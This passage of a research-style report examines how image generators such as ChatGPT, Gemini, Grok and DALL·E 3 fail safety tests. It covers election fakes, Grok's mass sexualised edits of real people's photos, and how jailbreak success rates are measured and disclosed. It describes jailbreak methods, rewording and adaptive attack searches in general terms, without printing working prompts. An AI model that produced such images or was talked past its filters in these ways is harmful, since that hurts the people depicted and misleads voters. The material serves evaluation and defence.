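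Stability AI replied that it had updated its policies on 1 March to explicitly ban creating or promoting disinformation and was still implementing the change, according to CNN's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*.

ChatGPT did refuse some requests at the time. Michigan Public (2024) reported in August that ChatGPT Plus had declined a plain request for a picture of someone stuffing a ballot drop box. In the month before that year's election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates on the two main tickets, according to a company figure cited by Greene et al. (2025). Plain requests were therefore common and the filters stopped many of them, but the share they stopped can't be calculated from this figure because it leaves out the requests that got through.

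The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested newer services in 2026 by asking for pictures that would support familiar false claims about voting. In the spring round, all six image generators it assessed produced fake election material, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The results included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a forged federal memo about ineligible voters, and an invented raid on people registering voters.

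The center repeated its requests in October, shortly before the midterm elections. The results for the three companies whose services changed most come from EconoTimes and from Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*:

| Company | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Occasionally produced realistic fakes | Produced cartoons instead, and its slower version refused to make a fake government memo |
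| Google (Gemini) | Produced fakes with a visible watermark | Produced more realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Produced the order, with some garbled text |

Only OpenAI's generator became significantly safer, while the other three changed little. OpenAI also fixed an inconsistency between two versions of ChatGPT. In the spring, one version would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, but the faster version would remove that label on request.

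The title of Ahmed and Doyle (2026), *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, seems too strong for the October results. Meta AI did become more willing in one reported case. Gemini had already been willing in the spring, and its fakes had become more convincing by October. That can matter just as much to a voter who sees one, but it is a different failure with a different remedy. Three services stayed much the same and one improved.

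It's also hard to say how often each generator complied. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said in an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*) that every tool had made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. Generators can respond differently to the same request on different attempts, so a refusal in April followed by a fake in October could be partly due to chance. Making each request ten times in each round would have made the change at Meta much easier to interpret.

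Some generators complied only in part. Runway's drew the requested scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, which removed the suggestion of fraud. The Brennan Center's researchers easily reversed the change. Ahmed argues that an outright refusal may sometimes be safer, and that seems right here, since the altered picture already contained most of what a forger would need.

The center contacted the major AI companies when it published its first results in August. Norden told Hendrix that everyone who had replied so far was receptive to talking.

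OpenAI's improvement may not extend to pictures of politicians. In late October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested claims about candidates, while the Brennan Center asked mainly about voting, so the service could have become stricter about ballots but not about politicians. In OpenAI's own September test, about 1% or fewer of the political prompts led to an unsafe picture the user would see. The size of the gap suggests that OpenAI and NewsGuard counted different things as failures.

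### Grok in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had few restrictions on pictures well before 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok AI* (2024) found that Grok could easily generate misleading pictures about that year's US election. During the Brennan Center's tests, Grok replied that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. A chatbot can be wrong about its own rules, but Norden thought the answer reflected instructions that xAI had published.

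A much more serious failure began in late December 2025 on X, the social network that xAI owned, where Grok could edit photos. Users started asking it in public replies to undress women in other people's photos or put them in bikinis, and Grok often did so without any bypass.

Reuters watched requests to Grok for ten minutes on the afternoon of 2 January 2026 and counted 102 attempts to have people edited into bikinis. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more, or at least 27% in all. The sample is small, but this is one of the few counts that includes requests Grok didn't fulfil.

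Later that month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, from 29 December to 8 January. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.62 million images that Grok made on X in that period. They classified 12,995 of the sample as photorealistic, sexualised pictures of people, and scaled up:

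$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}.$$

Because the sample is so large, the sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less precise relative to its size. The sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000, with a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

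The definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate of three million images much more than sampling error does. It included people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so some of the images may have been fairly ordinary beach pictures. The researchers also didn't analyse the requests behind the images, so they couldn't tell how many showed real people who hadn't consented, or how many of the original photos were already revealing. The number of violations was probably lower than three million.

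Even so, a separate estimate supports the scale. The New York Times estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, about 41% of its images in that time. The newspaper's analysis was more conservative and covered only women, which would account for much of the difference between the two estimates.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users.

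Reuters then tested whether the Grok chatbot would still sexualise photos of real people. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, telling Grok that the person in the photo had not consented. In mid-January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%), including 31 in which the reporters had also said that the person was particularly vulnerable. In late January, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%). With samples this small, the drop could be due to chance, and Reuters couldn't determine whether xAI had changed anything.

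Reuters also sent identical or very similar requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused, so a general limit of the technology can't explain Grok's failure. xAI didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly sent a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

### How much effort the failures took

The Grok cases required one plain sentence and a photo. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2024 testers reworded their requests, which takes a few minutes and no technical knowledge. *SneakyPrompt* used an automated search, which takes programming skill and produces a series of refused requests that an operator could notice. The attack test by Ma and colleagues falls somewhere in between, because other researchers had already done the difficult work and the testers sent each finished request once.

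More effort didn't go with higher success rates across these studies:

| Effort | Service and test | Attempts | Produced a picture the testers counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Grok, mid-January 2026 | 55 | 82% |
| Plain request | Grok, late January 2026 | 43 | 67% |
| Plain request | Nano Banana Pro, standard test | 315 | 40% |
| Plain request | Seedream 4.5, standard test | 315 | 52% |
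| Plain request, then rewording | Four generators, March 2024 | 160 | 41% |
| Prepared attack requests | Nano Banana Pro, stronger method | 300 | 28% |
| Prepared attack requests | Seedream 4.5, stronger method | 300 | 38% |

The rows can't be used to rank the services, because the forbidden pictures and the judges differ. They do show that a success rate is a poor measure of danger unless it is reported with the effort required. Seedream's 84% for hateful pictures under attack is almost the same as Grok's 82% in mid-January, but the attacks on Seedream used specially prepared requests, while anyone with a photo of a classmate could have made the request to Grok.

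When a generator produces a harmful picture in response to a plain request, the failure is usually easier for the company to fix. The company has to forbid that kind of picture and enforce the ban everywhere the generator is available. OpenAI did this for election fraud by switching to cartoons, and the refusals by Grok's competitors show that the same was possible for sexualised photos. X's restriction in January only partly fixed the problem, since Reuters could still get such pictures from the Grok chatbot.

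Casual rewording is harder to stop, because people can describe the same scene in many ways and most similar requests are innocent. For example, a newspaper may want a picture of a ballot box for an article about voting.

Sustained automated search is the hardest attack to measure from outside. A tester who sends thousands of near-identical requests may be blocked before finishing the test. The block counts as a successful defense, even if a later request would have worked. A fair test would therefore record the number of attempts before the first forbidden image and whether the operator intervened.

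## Why success rates for attacks on image generators disagree

In 2025, the developers of the RPG-RT attack reported a 31% success rate on DALL·E 3. In September 2026, researchers at White Circle, an AI safety company, reported 0.3% for the same attack on the same generator. Researchers have no shared definition of a success or an attempt. The two figures differ because the teams used different judges, counting methods and test requests, and possibly also because the service changed.

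### The White Circle study

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) set out to check earlier results on commercial generators and test their own attack. Team members labelled about 1,300 images as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as successes. The team used these labels to calibrate an automated judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given written criteria for each kind of forbidden image.

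Under this stricter judging, methods with reported success rates of up to about 30% fell to zero or close to it on DALL·E 3. The team's own attack, a program that adapts its requests to the service's responses, did better. It ran in two stages, the second of which reused what had worked in the first. These are the results for nudity, the main category in the study:

| Service | First stage: flagged by Gemini | First stage: confirmed by people | Second stage: flagged by Gemini | Second stage: confirmed by people |
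|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.84% | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.28% | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2, default filter setting | 2.32% | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.10% | 40.1% | not reported | not reported |

The headline figure of "up to 13%" covers only the first three services. For Leonardo.ai, the confirmed attack success rate was 40% in the first stage alone.

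GPT-Image-2 had the lowest rate for nudity, but the researchers estimate that the attack succeeded for 31% of prompts for hateful images and 19% for graphic violence.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

An automated judge can flag harmless pictures, which lowers its precision, or miss forbidden ones, which lowers its recall. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared Gemini with four detectors that earlier studies had used. For nudity on DALL·E 3, the comparison used 189 labelled pictures, of which 53 (28%) were violations. The last two columns below are worked out from the published precision and recall:

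| Judge | Precision | Recall | Pictures flagged (approximate) | Violation rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.67 | 0.08 | 6 | 3% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 0.25 | 0.11 | 24 | 13% |
| Q16-CLIP | 0.27 | 0.57 | 111 | 59% |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 120 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 | 55 | 29% |

NudeNet and Gemini have the same precision, but NudeNet found only 4 of the 53 violations, while Gemini found 37. Gemini's total is close to the true count partly by luck, because the 16 violations it missed nearly cancel out the 18 harmless pictures it flagged.

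To see what this does to a success rate, suppose an attack produces 1,000 images, of which 20 are real violations. The rate a judge reports is

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

A judge with NudeNet's figures detects between one and two of the 20 violations and flags about 2.4 images in all, so the study reports a success rate of about 0.2%. A judge with InternVL2's figures detects about 16 violations but flags 45 images in all, so the study reports about 4.5%. The true rate is 2%. The reported rates differ almost twentyfold, although the attack and the service are the same.

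This illustration assumes that precision stays the same, but precision depends on how common violations are. InternVL2 wrongly flagged about 78 of the 136 harmless pictures in the DALL·E 3 set. If it had the same error rate on the 980 harmless images in the example, it would flag about 560 of them, its precision would fall below 3%, and the reported rate would be about 58%. With NudeNet, the reported rate would be about 1.6%, close to the true rate, but roughly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

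Those figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers deliberately included many pictures that Gemini had scored highly, so the harmless pictures in their set were probably harder to judge than usual. The same choice may have inflated Gemini's recall, because a random sample would include more of the violations that Gemini scores low. A judge's precision and recall therefore mean little without a description of the pictures used to measure them.

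The success rate also depends on the cut-off score. Gemini scores each picture from 0 to 1, and the team counted those that scored 0.7 or higher. On a slightly different set of 177 DALL·E 3 pictures, 53 of them violations, a cut-off of 0.7 flags about 39% of the pictures, while a cut-off of 0.8 flags only 3%.

Some models refuse to judge such images. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, refused to score about 40% of a set of 582 labelled images. A study that excluded those images without reporting it might lose many of the worst ones.

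*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports gaps just as large between several judges' results for the commercial Stable Diffusion service. The average success rate of one attack, Groot, was 22.64% under the first judge, 18.27% under the second and 0.50% under a third. The first two averages are fairly close, but the rates for individual categories differ more. For self-harm, the rate was 24% under the first judge and 1.5% under the second, while for sexual content it was 18.5% under the first and 34% under the second.

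Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, studied the same problem in tests of text models. They reviewed 76 papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then had eight automated judges assess the same 1,040 responses from two models. The resulting attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human labeller's assessments gave 4.2% and 5.0%.

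One judge rated the first of the two models as more vulnerable and another the second, while the human labels showed little difference between them. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, most of them plainly harmless, but the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 violations the human labeller found. Only one person labelled the responses, so the labels are a useful reference but could contain mistakes.

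Judge errors distort success rates even more when an attack learns from the judge, because the attack can learn to produce harmless pictures that the judge mistakes for violations. Kharlapenko and colleagues rebuilt an attack called FGPI and ran it on a laboratory system. The attack's own judge counted it as successful for 55 of 75 prompts, but Gemini found violations for only five. With another method, the success rate fell from 100% to zero.

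### Correcting for a judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can estimate the true rate from the reported one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines when this works. Write $\theta$ for the true violation rate, $p$ for the share of outputs that the judge flags, $q_1$ for the judge's recall, and $q_0$ for the share of harmless outputs that it correctly leaves alone. Then

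$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

The denominator of the second formula, $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The formula divides any error in $p$ by $J$, so a small $J$ magnifies the error. On the DALL·E 3 pictures, $J$ is about 0.57 for Gemini, 0.22 for InternVL2 and 0.06 for NudeNet. An error of one percentage point in the share of pictures NudeNet flags would shift the corrected estimate by about 16 points. The correction is therefore of little use for a judge that misses almost every violation, as NudeNet does.

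Researchers also need to measure a judge's errors separately for each service. CLIP-NSFW had a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.11 on DALL·E 3, but 0.63 and 0.57 on GPT-Image-2. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 Microsoft paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured success rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other. In one of Fiedler's tests, which used exam questions, applying one model's correction to another made the better model look worse.

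Few studies do this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that researchers usually report a judge's raw rate without a confidence interval.

### Counting prompts, pictures and repeated tries

The 0.3% success rate that White Circle reported for RPG-RT is low partly because the team counted successes per call, not per prompt. The team made 990 calls to DALL·E 3, each requesting one picture, with 30 calls for each of 33 starting prompts. According to NudeNet, the judge that RPG-RT itself uses, the attack succeeded for 17 of the 33 prompts, or 52%. When the team rescored the pictures with Gemini, it found three violations in 990 calls, or 0.3%.

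The first rate, 52%, is per prompt, and the second is per call. The three pictures came from at most three of the 33 prompts, so Gemini's rate per prompt was between 3% and 9%. Better judging therefore explains a fall from 52% to 9% or less. The rest of the apparent fall comes from dividing by 990 calls instead of 33 prompts.

Kharlapenko and colleagues measured their own attack differently, requesting three pictures for each prompt and counting the prompt as a success if any of the three was a violation. The confirmed rate of 13.33% on DALL·E 3 is therefore the share of prompts that succeeded. The share of pictures that were violations could be anywhere from 4.4%, if each successful prompt produced exactly one, to 13.33%, if each produced three. Comparing 13.33% with the 0.3% for RPG-RT exaggerates the new attack's advantage, although its rate per picture is still much higher.

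Extra tries can raise a success rate enormously. If each try at a prompt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a well-known study of text models gave its own method that many tries per prompt, but judged an older method on a single final response. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for the older one.

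Chouldechova and colleagues also checked how well repetition works without any attack. An earlier study had reported that plain harmful prompts succeeded 31% of the time on a text model, Llama 2, with one try each. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the same prompts 50 times, with the model set to give varied answers, at least one try succeeded for 83% of them. The best attack in the earlier study had scored 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, which could account for the five-point difference. An attack on an image generator that gets several tries per prompt likewise needs to beat plain requests with the same number of tries.

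A success rate measured with one try per prompt can't be reliably converted into a rate for many tries. Suppose one service fails to block 10% of tries for every prompt, while another always fails on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. With one try per prompt, attacks succeed on about 10% of prompts on both services. With 30 tries per prompt, they succeed on 96% of prompts on the first service and still 10% on the second. Almost any forbidden request will eventually work on the first service, while the second has a few specific gaps that its operator could close.

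### Fixed tests and adaptive searches

A fixed test, like OpenAI's, shows how well different services or versions handle the same requests. An adaptive search changes its requests according to what the service blocks, so it shows what a persistent attacker could achieve with a given number of calls.

The success rate of an adaptive search depends on when researchers start counting. On DALL·E 3, White Circle's confirmed rate was 5.16% during the 2,500 calls of the first stage and 13.33% during the 1,500 calls of the second. The rate rose because the program was reusing approaches that had already worked, so the increase doesn't suggest that DALL·E 3 became less safe. A search that repeatedly exploits one weakness can also score higher than one that finds ten different weaknesses but has many failed attempts, even though an operator would learn more from the broader search.

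A low score on a fixed test is weak evidence that a service is safe. Kharlapenko and colleagues sent another group's published attack prompts to newer services. With Gemini as the judge, 0.8% of the prompts succeeded on DALL·E 3 and none did on GPT-Image-2. The adaptive search still found violations on both. Its 13.33% figure for DALL·E 3 would be just as misleading as an estimate of how often the service complied with forbidden requests in general, because the program chose requests similar to ones that had worked.

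The requests in a fixed test also need checking, because some may be allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden political prompts from the Llama 2 study against OpenAI's policy. They found that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. Image tests have similar problems. *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025) reports that the original labels in I2P, a widely used set of image prompts, don't always match human judgement.

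### How far people agree

Human labels are the standard for checking automated judges, but people disagree about these pictures as well. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of label pairs that agree, and $P_e$ is the share that would agree if people assigned the labels at random, using each label as often as the real labellers did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa for White Circle's labellers was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, depending on the service. On DALL·E 3 pictures in the other categories, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate.

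If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 75% of pictures, and a kappa of 0.24 means they agree on 62%. With agreement that low, a different group of labellers could produce a noticeably different success rate for hateful images. Some pictures are ambiguous, and Kharlapenko and colleagues mention red liquid that might or might not be blood.

Clearer instructions would probably have helped the labellers, who received only minimal guidance. *PC²* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026), a study of false political pictures made with ChatGPT, had five people label 20 pictures, discuss their disagreements and write shared guidelines. They then reached a kappa of 0.84 on another 20 pictures, which is much better, but the sample is small. The researchers then divided the main test's pictures among the five, so the agreement on those pictures is unknown.

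The low agreement also affects White Circle's results outside nudity. In most of those categories, Gemini flagged too many pictures to check them all, so White Circle multiplied the flagged rate by Gemini's precision on a labelled sample. For hateful images on DALL·E 3, this reduced the rate from 69.9% to 32.9%. The calculation removes false alarms but doesn't add back the violations that Gemini missed. For suicide images on DALL·E 3, where Gemini's recall was 0.37, the adjusted rate of 10.1% could be less than half the true rate.

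### Limits of the White Circle study

White Circle has a commercial interest in AI safety, and its researchers judged both their own attack and rival attacks. The labellers came from the author team, and the paper's account of the labelling doesn't mention hiding which attack produced each picture. Still, human review lowered the team's own rate too, cutting its second-stage result on DALL·E 3 from 24.44% to 13.33%. The 13.33% may be too low, because people seem to have reviewed only the pictures that Gemini flagged.

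The fairness of the comparison with rival methods depends partly on how well the team reproduced them. FGPI's developers had reported a success rate of 85.71% on DALL·E 3 but had released no usable code, so the team worked from the published description and reports FGPI results only on a laboratory system. For RPG-RT, the team used the public code but had to substitute 33 other prompts for the ten that the developers had hand-picked and not published. The substitution could greatly affect the results, because RPG-RT's few successes closely resembled its starting prompts, and it had no successes when the team gave it simpler ones.

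The rebuilt methods worked in their original laboratory settings. On open models, RPG-RT succeeded 75% of the time, compared with a published rate of 77%. SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt came within four percentage points of their published rates. Their failure on DALL·E 3 is therefore less likely to be due to poor rebuilding.

Stricter judging doesn't explain those three failures either, because SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt scored 0% on DALL·E 3 under their own judges as well as under human review. OpenAI may have strengthened the filters after the original tests, or the language models that the team substituted in PGJ and MACPrompt may have performed worse than the originals. The study makes a strong case that poor judges inflated some earlier results, but it can't show that every earlier result was wrong when published.

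The main results for commercial services have no confidence intervals. The second stage used three calls per prompt, so it covered at most 500 prompts for each service. If the prompts were independent, the 13.33% result would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the prompts were based on the same few approaches.

### A generator upgraded before publication

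Choi and colleagues tested 240 requests for false pictures of 36 political figures in ChatGPT. ChatGPT blocked all 240 plain requests. The researchers' attack succeeded 86.25% of the time when GPT-4o handled the conversation, 68.33% with GPT-5 and 76.25% with GPT-5.1. The image generator, gpt-image-1, was the same each time, so the differences probably come from the language models and filters around it.

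The researchers ran these tests with the models available on 12 November 2025 and confirmed on 25 November that the attack still worked. Before the study appeared in January 2026, OpenAI had replaced gpt-image-1 in ChatGPT with gpt-image-1.5, and the GPT-5 version was no longer accessible. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their results remain indicative. The results are a reasonable warning about the kind of weakness they found, but the study does not show whether the rate on the upgraded generator was 86%, 40% or close to zero.

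The developer versions didn't last much longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 23 October 2026 for gpt-image-1 and 1 December for gpt-image-1.5. White Circle's highest result for an OpenAI model is also out of date, because it was for DALL·E 3, which OpenAI removed from its developer service on 12 May, four months before the study appeared. OpenAI planned to retire DALL·E in ChatGPT on 30 August, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*. In November, OpenAI announced that it planned to shut down GPT-Image-2 on 10 February 2027.

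*PC²* also counted an attack as successful only if ChatGPT produced a picture, the picture kept the intended political meaning, and the person in it was recognisable. One older method scored 0% because nobody could identify the people in its pictures. It would have scored higher in a study that counted every picture the filters let through.

In a smaller test, Choi and colleagues sent the same requests to Google's Nano Banana Pro. The attack produced pictures for 85.42% of requests, almost the same as its success rate with GPT-4o. But plain requests produced pictures 76.67% of the time, so the attack added only about nine percentage points.

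### What a reported rate needs to state

Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their definition of harm and publish the judge's instructions, version and cut-off. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for the judge's error rates on each system and with each attack method. Given the disagreements between studies of image generators, a comparable rate needs at least:

- the service, model version, interface and filter setting, with the dates of the test;
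- the rule being tested, and whether borderline pictures count as violations;
- the judge and its cut-off, with its precision and recall on human-labelled pictures from the same service and the share of violations among them;
- how many people labelled each picture and how far they agreed;
- the numbers of prompts, pictures and successes, the number of tries per prompt, and how refusals count;
- whether the requests were fixed in advance or adapted to the service, and how many calls the researchers used to develop them;
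- the result for plain requests with the same number of tries;
- a confidence interval based on prompts, because pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

Two studies that report all of this may still have used different rules or numbers of tries. If researchers also published the outcome of every call, with a code number in place of each prompt, readers could often recalculate the rates on a common basis. These records would not reveal the attack or the pictures.

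## How weaknesses are reported, repaired and regulated

Someone who gets a commercial image generator to produce a forbidden picture has to decide whom to tell and how much to publish. Companies have long had channels for reporting ordinary software flaws, but reports about pictures often go through the same forms that customers use to complain about a bad answer. The security company Mindgard's dealings with OpenAI in 2026 show how badly this can work and how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company has repaired a weakness.

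### Mindgard's reports on ChatGPT and Grok

Mindgard is a British company whose business is finding gaps in AI safeguards so that developers can close them. In February 2026 it described a weakness that let it make nude pictures with ChatGPT and put the faces of public figures on them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard changed its prompt and still got such pictures, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026).

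In May, Mindgard reported a second weakness. A simple prompt made ChatGPT produce gory and sexualised pictures of invented adults, although the prompt mentioned neither gore nor sex. OpenAI sent only an automated reply. Mindgard believes OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but says the block was easy to get around.

The BBC asked OpenAI about the weakness in June and published its story on the 18th. The story, which also appears on Capital FM as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, quotes OpenAI as saying it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers told the BBC that further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures. Mindgard published its own account on 22 June. It later wrote that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix and that a follow-up audit had found the same behaviour.

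On 14 July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that the weakness also affected Grok, which now belongs to SpaceXAI. Mindgard supplied a video of the prompt working over the previous weekend. SpaceXAI didn't respond to Axios. Grok's terms of service warned users that suggestive or coarse requests might lead to sexual or violent output, but Mindgard's prompt hadn't explicitly asked for such output.

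When Axios tried the prompt, Grok refused every time. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true. If one attempt in 20 worked, a reporter who tried ten times would see only refusals about 60% of the time. But neither Axios nor Mindgard said how many attempts it made, so nobody can estimate the success rate.

Mindgard has a commercial reason to make such weaknesses sound serious. The BBC saw some of the pictures and how the prompt produced them, and OpenAI responded by adding safeguards, so there is little doubt that the ChatGPT weakness existed. Most of the evidence about Grok, and about how easily the ChatGPT weakness could be triggered, comes from Mindgard.

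### Blocking a prompt and repairing the weakness

A company can block a known prompt by setting a filter to recognise its wording. This is quick, and it stops people who copy the prompt from a website. But the generator can still make the same pictures, and someone may find different wording that produces them.

Mindgard says OpenAI seems to have added "a pretty simple classifier" and left the model's underlying tendency alone. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't settle it, because variants of the prompt would also keep working if OpenAI had retrained the model and the training hadn't carried over to new wording. The BBC understood that OpenAI was also adding protections that encouraged the model not to respond to the prompt with a picture, which sounds like more than a classifier.

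It also matters where in the safety stack a block sits. In its April card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes checks on the request, on uploaded images and on the finished picture. Rewording a request can defeat the first check, but it doesn't change how a bloodied body looks in the finished picture. Mindgard received its pictures, so they had got past the last check as well. Improving that check would probably protect against more variants than blocking the prompt would.

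It would also be harder to get right. OpenAI's rules allow extreme gore in some scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts, so a filter that blocked every picture of a wound would block some permitted images.

To find out whether a repair holds, testers need to try new variants, preferably written by people who don't know how the company made the repair. If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the highest success rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is

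$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Thirty refusals in a row are consistent with an attack success rate of almost 10%, and 300 with a rate of 1%. The testers would need to vary the prompts, because they would learn very little about other wordings by sending the same one 300 times. They would also need to send similar harmless requests, to check that the company hadn't started refusing far more of everything, and repeat the test after later updates.

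The Brennan Center's October retest, in which Ahmed and Doyle repeated the spring requests, is a useful example of the last step. But once such requests are public, a company could block those and little else. A retest that mixed old requests with unpublished ones could show whether it had done so.

Companies may not yet be able to make fixes that hold against every variant. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating AI models who was not involved in Mindgard's research, told the BBC that the companies faced a "mountainous" task, because ways around protections improve along with the protections. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested in 2025. A company can still make a weakness much harder to exploit, and testing variants would measure how much harder.

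### Who answers a report

OpenAI handled another report it received that month differently from Mindgard's. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of text models, describes a report submitted through OpenAI's content form on 20 May. OpenAI replied within days and passed the findings to the teams responsible. The researchers also reported the problem twice that day through Gemini's feedback tool and heard nothing from Google. They got no meaningful answer from Anthropic to reports sent in April and May, so they emailed individual Anthropic researchers at addresses found in published papers.

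A later report about image generators got no better response than Mindgard's. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) studies a weakness involving the text that generators draw inside images. Its researchers reported the weakness on 24 August through OpenAI's content form and the feedback channel in Google AI Studio, Google's service for developers. By 15 September neither company had sent a substantive response. Three weeks is a short time to repair a model, but the companies could have acknowledged the report by then.

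Google handles conventional security flaws differently. *Robot Visions* (2026) describes a way to defeat reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. The researchers reported it on 6 September through Bug Hunters, Google's site for security reports, and received an issue number. The number gives both sides a record to refer to, but it doesn't guarantee a repair.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, often exclude the kind of weakness that Mindgard found. When Google opened a reward programme for AI products in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its rules) and harmful content, and asked people to report them through the product. OpenAI's safety bounty, launched in March 2026, covers misuse of AI agents, among other risks, but excludes general jailbreaks. A practical reason for these exclusions is that anyone can produce large numbers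 of slightly different prompts, and paying for each one would be expensive and do little for safety. The companies could instead pay a single reward for a weakness that works across many variants.

Sometimes a third party, rather than the developer, pays people who find flaws. Mozilla founded the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN) in 2024 to do this for generative AI. One of its entries, on DALL·E 3, lists a disclosure date of 13 March 2025 and a publication date of 2 September, nearly six months later, and rates the severity as low (0DIN, 2025). An outside programme can reward the finder and keep a dated record, but it can't make OpenAI repair anything.

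### Publishing or holding back

The BBC didn't reveal the prompt and showed some of the pictures with most of the bodies blacked out. Malwarebytes, a security company, wrote about the case but chose not to link to Mindgard's post, partly because the pictures might distress readers and partly because OpenAI had apparently not answered Mindgard when the post appeared. (By then OpenAI had answered the BBC.)

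White Circle, whose measurements appear in the previous section, contacted the vendors before publishing. Kharlapenko and colleagues are withholding their final prompts and the strategies their program found. They plan to release the criteria their automated judge used for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury, but not those for hate and suicide. The released criteria should help other researchers compare results, since success rates depend heavily on the judge.

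The case for publishing attacks in full is strongest when defenders need the details more than attackers do. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected hidden text people had placed on the software site GitHub to mislead AI programming tools. The attacks were already public, and the study released them with a warning so that developers could test their tools against real examples. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) argues that reproducing its attack takes one idea, while detecting it depends on details that are easy to miss. It releases the training and detection methods, but only researchers whose requests are approved can get the altered models.

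Publicity can also get a company to act. OpenAI had sent Mindgard only an automated reply, but it took further measures against Mindgard's prompt after the BBC called. Mindgard makes a broader version of this argument in *Cursor 0day*, a post about an unrepaired flaw in an AI programming tool, and calls full disclosure "the only protection left" in the post's title.

That argument is weaker for image generators. People who learn of a dangerous flaw in a programming tool can stop using it, but a woman whose photo someone turns into a nude picture may never have used the generator, and learning of the flaw gives her no way to protect herself. Publishing a working prompt would also immediately increase the number of people who could misuse it, because using one takes no technical skill.

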